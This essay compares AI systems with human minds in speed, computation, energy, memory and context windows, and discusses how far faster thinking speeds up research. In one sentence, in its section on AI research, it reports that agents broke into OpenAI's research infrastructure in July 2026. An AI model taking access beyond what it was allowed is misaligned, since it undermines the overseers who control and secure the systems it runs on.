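|---|---|---|
| Expert typing | 2.7 | 0.75 |
| Speaking | 3.6 | 1 |
| Silent reading | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45–54 | 13–15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55–69 | 15–19 |
| Qwen 3.5 on split hardware, one request | 163 | 46 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,538 | 430 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 4,800 |

So far, no model is both very fast and very capable. Celeris-1 scores 6 on Artificial Analysis's general test of intelligence, compared with up to 57 for GPT-6 Astra. The mind Bostrom describes, running at 10,000 times human speed, would have to write about 36,000 tokens a second. The Taalas chip reaches nearly half that rate, but the model it runs is far from superintelligent.

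The best models also use much of their speed to think for longer. At its lowest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra begins its answer after about 3 seconds and scores 43 on the test. At the highest setting, it scores 57 but takes 200 seconds to begin. At 45 tokens a second, it could write about 9,000 tokens of reasoning in that time, which a person would need 42 minutes to say aloud. A human expert who already knew the answer to a hard question could still reply sooner.

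Machines that people reach over the internet react little or no faster than a person. The quickest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, a small model called Tiny Aya Global, begins its answer after 0.19 seconds, and a person can press a button about 0.2 seconds after a light comes on. This comparison favors people, since answering a question takes more thought than noticing a light. Simple programs, such as those that trade shares, can react in millionths of a second.

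Tokens per second is an imperfect measure of thinking. People don't put all their thoughts into words, and a good mathematician may get further with one sentence than a weak model does with a thousand. The measure works best for comparing a machine with a person who would go through much the same steps.

### How much computation a brain does

Another way to compare speeds is to count the operations a brain and a chip each do in a second. The number is known for chips, but neurons don't do arithmetic, so researchers have to estimate how much arithmetic it would take to match what a brain does.

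The most thorough review is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He wrote it for the foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating the answer.

The mechanistic method counts what the brain's parts do. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which passes on perhaps 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each spike, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The highest estimate is 10,000 times the lowest because the uncertainties in the three figures multiply.

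The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Moravec got his estimate of 10¹⁴ by comparing the retina with programs that detect edges and movement in images, then scaling up to the whole brain. This assumes that the programs do everything the retina does, and that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as the retina.

The limit method uses energy to set an upper bound. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Real brains probably work far below this bound. The communication method, which Carlsmith only sketched, estimates how much information neurons can send one another and what computer could move as much.

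Carlsmith concluded that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at its tasks. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent.

Some of the disagreement with earlier estimates comes from the assumed firing rate. Bostrom arrived at 10¹⁷ by assuming that signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second. With average firing rates of 1.5 to 4 spikes a second, the same calculation gives only a few times 10¹⁵.

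Estimates also differ because researchers are estimating different things. In a 2008 study of brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain's spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ operations a second, simulating the electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts 10²², and including the cells' chemistry 10²⁵. These figures are for copying a brain. Matching its performance may take far less computation, just as a pocket calculator multiplies better than any person without simulating neurons.

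Language models now provide some evidence about how much computation it takes to match human performance. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example uses 200 billion operations for each token, so at 80 tokens a second it does 1.6 × 10¹³ operations a second. That is less than a fiftieth of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, and a model of this size can write a competent essay many times faster than a person. But a brain composing an essay is also seeing, hearing, keeping the body upright and learning from the experience, so the comparison doesn't show that Carlsmith's figure is too high.

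By most of these estimates, raw computation is no longer scarce. One B200 does about 4.5 times as many operations a second as Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ for the brain, while matching Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁷ would take 22 B200s. This capacity mostly lets the operator run more trains of thought at once. It doesn't make a single one much faster, because the chip still has to fetch the parameters for each token.

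### Energy

A B200 uses up to about 1,000 watts, as much as 50 brains. Whether it is less energy-efficient than a brain depends on which estimate of the brain's computation is right.

| Brain's operations per second | B200 chips needed to match it | Power those chips use |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.002 | 2 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.2 | 220 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | 22 | 22,000 watts |
| 10¹⁸ | 220 | 220,000 watts |

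At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵, the brain is about eleven times as efficient as the chip. At 10¹⁷ it is more than a thousand times as efficient, and at 10¹³ the chip is more efficient. The chip figures leave out cooling and the rest of the data centre, and they assume that the arithmetic circuits are always busy, which they rarely are.

Comparing energy per token avoids having to estimate how much a brain computes. A person who speaks at 3.6 tokens a second on 20 watts of brain power uses about 5.6 joules a token. A B200 chip that generates 80 tokens a second for a single customer uses 12.5 joules a token, about twice as much. If the same chip serves a hundred customers at once, it uses about 0.13 joules a token, some 45 times less than the speaker.

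That comparison favours the machine when it answers straight away. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer, the whole reply takes about 1,300 joules, even with a hundred customers sharing the chip. A person who knew what to say could give an answer of the same length for about 560 joules. Ten minutes of thinking first would add another 12,000 joules for their brain.

Electricity is cheap enough that a fast machine doesn't need to be efficient. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a B200 chip costs ten cents an hour to power. Energy becomes a serious constraint when an operator runs many copies. At 2,000 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, a one-gigawatt data centre could run 500,000 chips. If each chip served a hundred conversations at once, the data centre could handle 50 million, each at about 22 times the speed of speech.

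## How much more machines remember

A language model with a trillion parameters can store thousands of times as much information as an adult can be shown to remember. But the synapses in one human brain might be able to hold hundreds of times as much as the model. Both comparisons are based on measurements, but the results differ because the first uses what a person demonstrably remembers and the second uses how much the brain could store.

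### What people can show they remember

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used how fast people learn and forget to estimate that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple-choice, so even a vague memory could earn a mark. Often a group that had never seen the material took the same test, which showed how much of the score came from guessing.

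Landauer then had to turn test scores into bits. He imagined that each picture a person sees leaves a random code in memory, according to *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019). There are 16,384 possible 14-bit codes, so if someone has stored codes for 1,000 pictures, a new picture has about a 6 percent chance of matching one of them and looking familiar. Shorter codes would produce more of these mistakes, so the code length can be estimated from the error rate. Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per item.

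Landauer divided the amount people remembered by the time they spent studying, and got close to two bits a second for every kind of material. At that rate, a person awake for 16 hours a day would gain 42 million bits a year, and 2.9 billion in 70 years. When Landauer also allowed for forgetting, his estimates were still around a billion bits. Merkle thinks the figure is accurate only to within a factor of ten or so.

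The low total fits Zheng and Meister's estimate that people take in only about 10 bits a second. At that rate, someone who kept every bit from 70 years of waking life would still have only 15 billion.

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that an adult's knowledge of English takes up 12.5 million bits. Word meanings account for 12 million of those. They assumed 40,000 words and idioms, and described each meaning by its position along 300 dimensions, at one bit per dimension. The sound patterns of the words add 400,000 bits, and grammar adds only about 700. This estimate is about 1 percent of Landauer's total, though the true figure could be three times higher or sixteen times lower.

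Landauer's estimate leaves out skills. For example, he didn't measure how many bits a person stores in learning to ride a bicycle, and that would be hard to test with multiple-choice questions.

### What a brain might be able to hold

Counting synapses gives a much larger number. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used electron microscope images of rat hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form new memories. In a few places, one nerve fibre had made two synapses on the same branch of another cell. Both had received the same signals, so if experience sets a synapse's size, the two should be the same size, and any difference is noise.

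They did match closely. Across 17 such pairs from three rats, sizes within a pair typically varied by about 8 percent of the pair's average, while the largest synapses were 60 times as big as the smallest. With that much noise, one synapse has to be about 17 percent bigger than another before their sizes can reliably be told apart. The whole range therefore holds about 26 distinguishable sizes, and picking one of 26 takes 4.7 bits. Larger synapses are stronger, so Bartol and colleagues take 4.7 bits as the amount of information one synapse can store.

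The human neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses by a widely used count. At 4.7 bits each, they would hold 7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 88 terabytes, which is 700,000 times Landauer's figure.

This calculation applies a result from 17 pairs of rat synapses to the whole human cortex. It also counts the states a synapse can be in, not how much a person could ever recall. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* explains that an ideal observer could read the strength of every synapse directly, whereas a brain has to recover memories through the firing of cells. Synapses often fail to pass on a spike, so a single spike reveals little about a synapse's strength. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse which responds to one spike in ten would have to average over 1,300 spikes to reach the precision they saw, which takes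 22 minutes at one spike a second.

Another estimate, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, starts from 5 to 10 bits per synapse and divides by ten because the brain probably stores things redundantly. But it assumes 10¹⁵ synapses, so it still arrives at about 10¹⁵ bits. The true capacity could also be higher than any of these figures. According to *Graceful forgetting* (de Cheveigné, 2025), memories may partly reside in the growth of new connections, in other kinds of brain cell or even in RNA. De Cheveigné also reports that memory researchers are divided on whether the brain keeps everything it senses.

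Landauer speculated that people might need far more hardware than their memories seem to fill because the spare capacity lets them retrieve facts flexibly and creatively.

### What a language model holds

It is easier to measure the memory of a language model, because researchers can control everything it learns. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's date and city of birth, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. There were 200 possible birth cities, for instance, so a city carried 7.6 bits. Together the facts about one person came to about 47 bits, plus a few for the name. (The place of work added nothing, because everybody worked at their employer's headquarters.)

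Models of many sizes and designs could store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with ten million parameters could learn the biographies of roughly 350,000 people. Such models learn more than the wording of the biographies, since with some further training they can answer questions about the people described.

The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, they had stored only 1 bit per parameter. When worthless text made up seven eighths of the training text, capacity for the useful facts after 100 exposures fell twentyfold. Putting a special label in front of every useful passage, much as a web address identifies an article from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to twofold.

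*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured memory by training models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, and each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 11 bits of information. If a trained model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, identifying that token takes only one more bit, so the model must have stored the other ten. The total number of stored bits across all the strings rose as strings were added, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

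These constants depend on the experiment. Doubling the size of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. A similar test with random labels, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), gave just 0.78. These are the amounts that models actually stored, so better training might fit in more.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text, and the result is relevant to Griffiths's idea that limits push a mind towards abstraction. The models memorized individual passages until they ran out of room, and only then began to learn general patterns. One explanation is that a full model has to save space by sharing information between passages. Large models are normally trained on more text than they can memorize. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6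 bits per parameter, it had room for one bit per 520 tokens.

De Cheveigné proposes that human memory works in a similar way, by repeatedly summarizing old experiences to make room for new ones. A summary has to keep enough detail to be summarized again. If someone remembers only that Monday's average temperature was 10 degrees and Tuesday's was 20, they can't work out the average of all the readings. If they also remember that there were two readings on Monday and eight on Tuesday, they can calculate that it was 18 without remembering any individual reading.

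### Comparing the two

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters holds 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or 450 gigabytes. This figure is rough because Morris and colleagues derived the 3.6 bits from models with no more than 20 million parameters.

| What is counted | Bits | Compared with the trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| An adult's knowledge of English | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 290,000 times smaller |
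| Landauer's estimate of long-term memory | 10⁹ | 3,600 times smaller |
| A trillion parameters at 3.6 bits | 3.6 × 10¹² | – |
| 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 200 times larger |

The last two human figures measure different things, and neither exactly matches the model's. Landauer counted what people could show on a test. The nearest equivalent for a model is Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter, which makes the model's memory 2,000 times as large as a person's. The synapse figure counts physical states, so it should be compared with the physical size of the parameters. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each contain 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and by that measure the brain's memory is 44 times as large as the model's.

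Landauer's figure is the better one for comparing how much machines and people can store and recall, because nobody benefits from a memory they can't recall. The machine would still be well ahead even if Landauer's estimate were a hundred times too low. The synapse figure is more relevant to how large a machine would need to be to do everything a brain does, including the skills Landauer left out.

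Computers can also keep exact copies of text outside the model. Five 20-terabyte hard drives can hold more than the 88 terabytes in the synapse estimate. A system that can search those drives has a long-term memory with no practical limit, so the harder questions are what it can find and how much it can use at once.

### Chunks

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller pointed out that people can repeat back only about seven random digits, letters or words. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the real limit is about four, because silent repetition and grouping had inflated the earlier figure. Bostrom's "four or five" is close to Cowan's estimate.

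These are counts of chunks, which are groups of items that a person has learned to treat as one. The digits 149217891945 are twelve items to a young child, but three to someone who recognizes the years of Columbus's first voyage, the French Revolution and the end of the Second World War.

Because chunks come from long-term memory, experts can fit more information into the same small number of chunks. A chess master who sees a position from a real game for five seconds can put nearly all the pieces back, while a novice can replace three or four. When the pieces are arranged at random, the master loses most of this advantage because few of the patterns are familiar.

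It is therefore hard to say how many bits working memory holds. *One Minute Every Moment*, a forum post, estimates this from the memory champion Andrea Muzii, who memorized 630 digits in five minutes. Random digits carry 3.3 bits each, so he stored about 2,100 bits, or 300 for each of seven chunks. But competitors like Muzii usually turn digits into images and imagine placing them along a familiar route, which uses long-term memory. His result is better evidence of how fast a trained person can store information, and the rate, 7 bits a second, is in line with Zheng and Meister's estimate.

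### Context windows

A language model's context window holds far more text than a person can keep in mind at once. GPT-3, released in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, can each take a million tokens. Meta advertises ten million for Llama 4 Scout, from 2025.

A model's context window takes up far more memory than the text in it. For every token, the model stores a set of numbers at each layer, which it uses to compare each new token with all the earlier ones. Meta's Llama 3 70B stores about a third of a megabyte per token. At that rate, a million tokens would need 330 gigabytes, while the text alone would need about five megabytes.

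Models do not use everything in a long window equally well. In early tests, researchers hid an unusual sentence in a long document and asked a question about it. Many models got nearly perfect scores, but they could often find the sentence just by looking for words from the question. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues published a test called NoLiMa that removes this clue. The document might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. With 32,000 tokens of text, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half as well as they did on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3 percent to 69.7 percent.

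Another test uses a long conversation containing eight almost identical requests, such as for a poem about the same animal. The model has to reproduce the answer to one of them, for example the third. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent with a million tokens of text, or about 750,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model released about four months earlier, scored 18.5 percent. Models are evidently improving quickly at this task. A person who read that much text once would have almost no chance of reproducing the right poem.

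Still, a context window is more like a desk covered in open books than like human working memory. Everything on the desk is easy to look up, but the reader thinks about only a little of it at a time. A fairer comparison with Cowan's four would be the number of separate things a model can combine in a single pass through its layers. Nobody has a good measure of that number, but the drop in scores on NoLiMa suggests that it is far below a million.

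### Learning after training

A model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use. It can learn a new fact from its context window after a single mention, but the fact is lost when the conversation ends unless the program saves it somewhere. At the speed of speech, about 3.6 tokens a second, a conversation would fill a million-token window in 77 hours, or about five waking days.

One remedy is to have the model save notes on what it has learned to a file, which the program adds to the context window next time. Another is retrieval, in which a program divides a large collection of documents into passages and represents each as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then finds the passages closest to a question and adds them to the window. Both methods let a model recall exact wording from years ago, which people rarely can. Every copy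 of the model can also use the same notes.

Both methods depend on finding the right passage. A mechanic who hears a rattle may remember a car from ten years ago in which a loose heat shield made the same noise. A program that searches its notes for rattles will miss that car if the note mentions only the heat shield. De Cheveigné raises a related problem. Noticing that two memories are alike when nobody is looking for either could mean comparing every pair, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of memories.

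A computer could compare every pair of notes in even a very large collection. A million notes make about 500 billion pairs. If each comparison takes 2,000 operations, a B200 chip could in principle do them all in under a second. A billion notes would take two and a half days. Deciding which resemblances matter is harder.

A developer can also keep training the model to add new knowledge to its parameters, but this can damage what it already knows. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it quickly forgot how to add one. Developers now reduce such losses by mixing old material with the new. Knowledge gained this way can also be oddly narrow. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as who composed a certain piece of music. Given the composer or the piece, a model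 could name the other only if it had learned them in that order. When the same fact is in its context window, a model can usually use it in both directions.

People are much better at this kind of lasting learning. Someone who hears once that a friend has moved to Leeds will probably still remember it next month, and will think of it when a train stops there. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed hundreds of exposures to store their facts efficiently. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13, while the 8-billion-parameter model mentioned by Morris and colleagues was trained on the equivalent of 11 trillion, more than 100,000 times as many. Models hold far more knowledge than people because they are trained on so much text, even though they learn less from each page.

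### Whether a larger working memory would replace calculation

Some evidence supports Bostrom's suggestion that a larger working memory could replace laborious calculation. In 2005 the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues showed people graphs of several factors that each changed the effects of the others. The participants had experience of interpreting data, but they did worse with four factors than with three, and with five they were only guessing. A mind that could hold ten factors at once might find the same graphs easy.

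Chess masters also provide some evidence that considering more information at once seems to replace some calculation. They have ordinary working memories but group the pieces into much larger chunks, and they often see at a glance a threat that a beginner has to work out move by move. People can therefore gain part of this advantage through practice.

But the number of relationships grows much faster than the number of items. Eight medicines can be paired in 28 ways, but there are 247 ways to combine two or more of them. With 1,000 items, there are nearly 500,000 pairs and about 10³⁰¹ combinations. If every combination behaved differently, neither a person nor a mind that could hold 1,000 items at once could grasp them all. A larger working memory helps most when only a few of the relationships matter.

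Language models also show that a large memory isn't enough. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, and it got 59 percent right. Its context window could have held both numbers more than a thousand times over. The errors probably arose because a model can do only a limited number of steps in one pass through its layers. Models do better at such tasks when they write out the intermediate steps, which is the laborious calculation that Bostrom hoped a larger memory would avoid.

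*The nature of properly human mathematics* (2022) contrasts the seven or so objects that a mathematician can keep in mind with the huge short-term memory of a computer, and notes that some theorems have proofs that are very long compared with their statements. A mind that held a whole proof in memory could check all the lines at the same time, because whether a line follows depends only on lines that are already there. It would still have to search for the proof in sequence, trying one idea and seeing where it led before choosing the next.

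## Whether faster thinking brings faster results

Most projects involve more than thinking. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and an architect has to wait for the council to approve a plan. Faster thinking doesn't shorten these waits, so a project may speed up much less than the thinking does.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described a similar problem in computers with many processors. Extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, and before long the rest of the program takes up most of the time. The same arithmetic applies to thinking. If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project and becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

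1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are waiting for a laboratory to run tests. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the 90 days shrink to about two hours, but the tests still take 10 days, so the whole project goes about 9.9 times as fast. Making thinking a million times faster would add little more, because the 10 days of testing keep the project from ever going more than 10 times as fast.

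| Share of project that is thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 |

As thinking gets faster, the share of a project spent waiting has a larger effect on how much sooner the project finishes. If thinking becomes 10 times faster, the overall speedup for a project that is 99.9 percent thinking is less than twice that of a project that is 90 percent thinking. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the first project's speedup is about 50 times the second's.

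The formula treats the waiting time as fixed, but good planning can often reduce it. If the 10 days consist of ten one-day tests, and more careful thought shows that three would settle the question, the project takes just over three days and goes 32 times as fast. The laboratory could also run all ten tests on the same day if none depends on another's result.

### Ceilings on intelligence

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argues against runaway, exponential growth in machine intelligence, although he expected AI to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He repeats Vinge's point about the fast-thinking dog and adds that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, which a faster clock speed may not shorten.

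Walsh also thinks the gains from self-improvement could shrink. Suppose an AI system starts at 100 on some scale of intelligence, and its first redesign adds 50 points. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the score rises to 150, 175, then 187.5, but never reaches 200. A faster machine would only get close to 200 sooner. But the ceiling depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink. If each redesign added 90 percent as much as the one before, the score would approach 600. Walsh correctly observes that progress in AI has often been easy at first and hard later, but we can't work out where the ceiling is from that.

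AI systems now write code and run experiments for the laboratories that build their successors, which weakens another of his arguments. Ten years earlier, he had distinguished being good at a task from being able to improve one's own ability, and noted that deep learning had not improved deep learning.

Mathematics imposes limits too. Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps. Since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only ten more choices in the same time. Walsh concedes that shortcuts often work well in practice, and a better method can help far more than a faster computer. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. According to this hypothesis, the number of steps needed to solve a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT grows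 exponentially with the puzzle's size. The new algorithm may be too slow to be useful, but it disproves a limit that many researchers had taken for granted.

Other limits are more secure. Genewein and colleagues list several that would apply to any superintelligence. No program can work out, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Signals can't travel faster than light, so an AI on Earth that steered a rover on Mars would wait between about 6 and 44 minutes to see the result of each move. Landauer's principle applies too, but today's chips are nowhere near the minimum energy it sets for erasing a bit. A B200 uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is tens of millions of times the minimum for one bit. (Each operation handles many bits, so the real margin is smaller, but still enormous.)

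The limits on Genewein and colleagues' list that matter most today are the more ordinary ones: experiments run in real time unless someone can simulate them accurately, building things takes time and energy, and measurements are never perfectly precise. They admit that one can't tell from the list whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as cure ageing.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, that intelligence has many dimensions and can't be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than either. He thinks every mind involves trade-offs, so a general one can't outperform specialists at their own work.

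Kelly gives a good reason not to expect a single speed-up for all kinds of work, but he goes too far in calling "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. Cars vary in many ways, and we can still say that one is better than another if it is faster, safer, cheaper and roomier. A general system can also use specialized ones as tools. For example, a language model that multiplies badly can use a calculator, as people do.

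### Waiting for experiments

Kelly's more relevant objection is to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody can find out how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking, because the data aren't there. Someone has to do the experiments, and these can't be rushed because a cell's metabolism can't be sped up.

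Particle physics fits Kelly's argument. Peter Higgs and other theorists predicted a new particle in 1964, but physicists confirmed it only in 2012, after building the Large Hadron Collider. If the theorists had thought a thousand times faster, the confirmation would have come at almost the same time. But Kelly overstates the point when he says that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider. Einstein worked out general relativity mostly from facts that physicists already knew, and today's archives may contain enough information for similar discoveries.

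Simulation can replace some experiments. Kelly points out that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only if it leaves something out, and that people have to test what it left out in the real world, at real-world speed. This is a bigger problem in some subjects than in others. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead because they can ignore nearly everything about the Moon except its motion. A simulated patient would have to include far more, and biologists don't yet know which details they can safely omit.

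Testing a drug can take years, even when AI helped find it. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026) announces the start of a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug the company found with AI for a disease that scars the lungs. Phase 3 is usually the last and largest stage of testing before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Doctors have to give the drug to many patients and see whether their lungs get worse more slowly.

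If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, an AI that found it instantly would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. Better thinking could help more by choosing better drugs to test. Roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI doubled the success rate, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if each drug took just as long to test.

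### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument from experiments to the whole economy. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. Even after a sudden advance in methods, they expect the two slower stages, product development and adoption, to take decades.

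AlphaZero and self-driving cars both improve through feedback, but at very different speeds. AlphaZero taught itself chess in only a few hours by playing against itself. A better self-driving car can drive in harder conditions and so collect better data for the next version, but this process took more than twenty years. A mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers could extend the tests only a little at a time.

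Such testing reveals problems that can be hard to foresee. The software company Epic built a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors often prescribe them because they suspect sepsis, so the program had partly learned to detect diagnoses that doctors had already made.

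Even without such dangers, organizations change slowly. Electric generators had hardly any effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Factory owners gained little when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganized the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey showing that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

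AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes both the slow adoption and the speed limits. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Adoption can be fast in an organization that wants it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own) at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices. OpenAI is not a typical employer, but software companies and research groups can get results from AI without waiting for hospitals and factories to change.

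### The Navier–Stokes proof and the Bun port

Computers have greatly sped up some work that is almost entirely thinking. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one mathematician if each agent worked only as fast as a mathematician.

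The agents never had to wait for an experiment, and a computer could check their proof. Much of the speed came from using many agents, as we would expect if the ability to copy them matters more than clock rate. But the 88 hours may not cover all the thinking. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people had already done some of the hardest part, choosing an approach.

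In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, into the programming language Rust. Claude translated 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. A programmer translating 500 lines a day would have needed 1,070 working days, or more than four years. The new program had to do the same things as the old one, so an agent could find mistakes by running both on the same input.

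These cases count against one of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. They accept that people are slow, but say this is irrelevant in most areas because few jobs require fast reactions or long, rapid calculations. In the exceptions, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people can leave the fast part to a simple automatic tool. Neither mathematics nor translating a program requires fast reactions, yet getting years of work done in days is valuable. It can also change which projects people attempt, since few companies would pay a programmer for four years to write a program that does what the old one did.

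### AI research

Research on AI itself falls in between. Much of it is thinking and writing code, but researchers also have to train models to find out whether an idea works, which can take hours to months. If AI greatly sped up this research, the better models that resulted could speed it up further, so the size of the speedup matters a great deal.

In November, OpenAI followed its September report with a second *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without help completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better agents may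 not account for all of the increase.

The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Watching a training run mostly means noticing when something looks wrong. Code for running models has to be correct and fast, and fit into a large existing system.

These success rates allow a rough estimate of how much agents could speed up research. If agents did 46 percent of the work instantly and researchers did the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law implies that research would go about 1.9 times as fast. OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's staff they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40 percent. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without, the agents raise each person's output by about two thirds. Both estimates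 are crude, and the second rests on opinion, but they are far below what one might expect given that, in August, OpenAI's agents were already doing 3.1 working days of work for every day a person worked.

OpenAI gives an explanation much like Amdahl's. As agents take over the easier tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of the researchers' time and become a bottleneck, as does the supply of computing power. People also still have to help with longer tasks, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company's summary that "humans are still central to AI development".

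Safety concerns can also slow research. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had broken into its research infrastructure. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected safety to limit mainly the use of AI, but this pause limited its development.

Google found even less acceleration. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) describes no significant end-to-end speed-up in the company's AI research, although AI had automated some parts. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

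Six weeks later, the Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu seemed to take a different view. In an interview reported in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google launched four of them in five weeks. The two accounts may be compatible, since a laboratory can release models more often without making faster progress. The October finding deserves more weight because Google based it on a systematic assessment.

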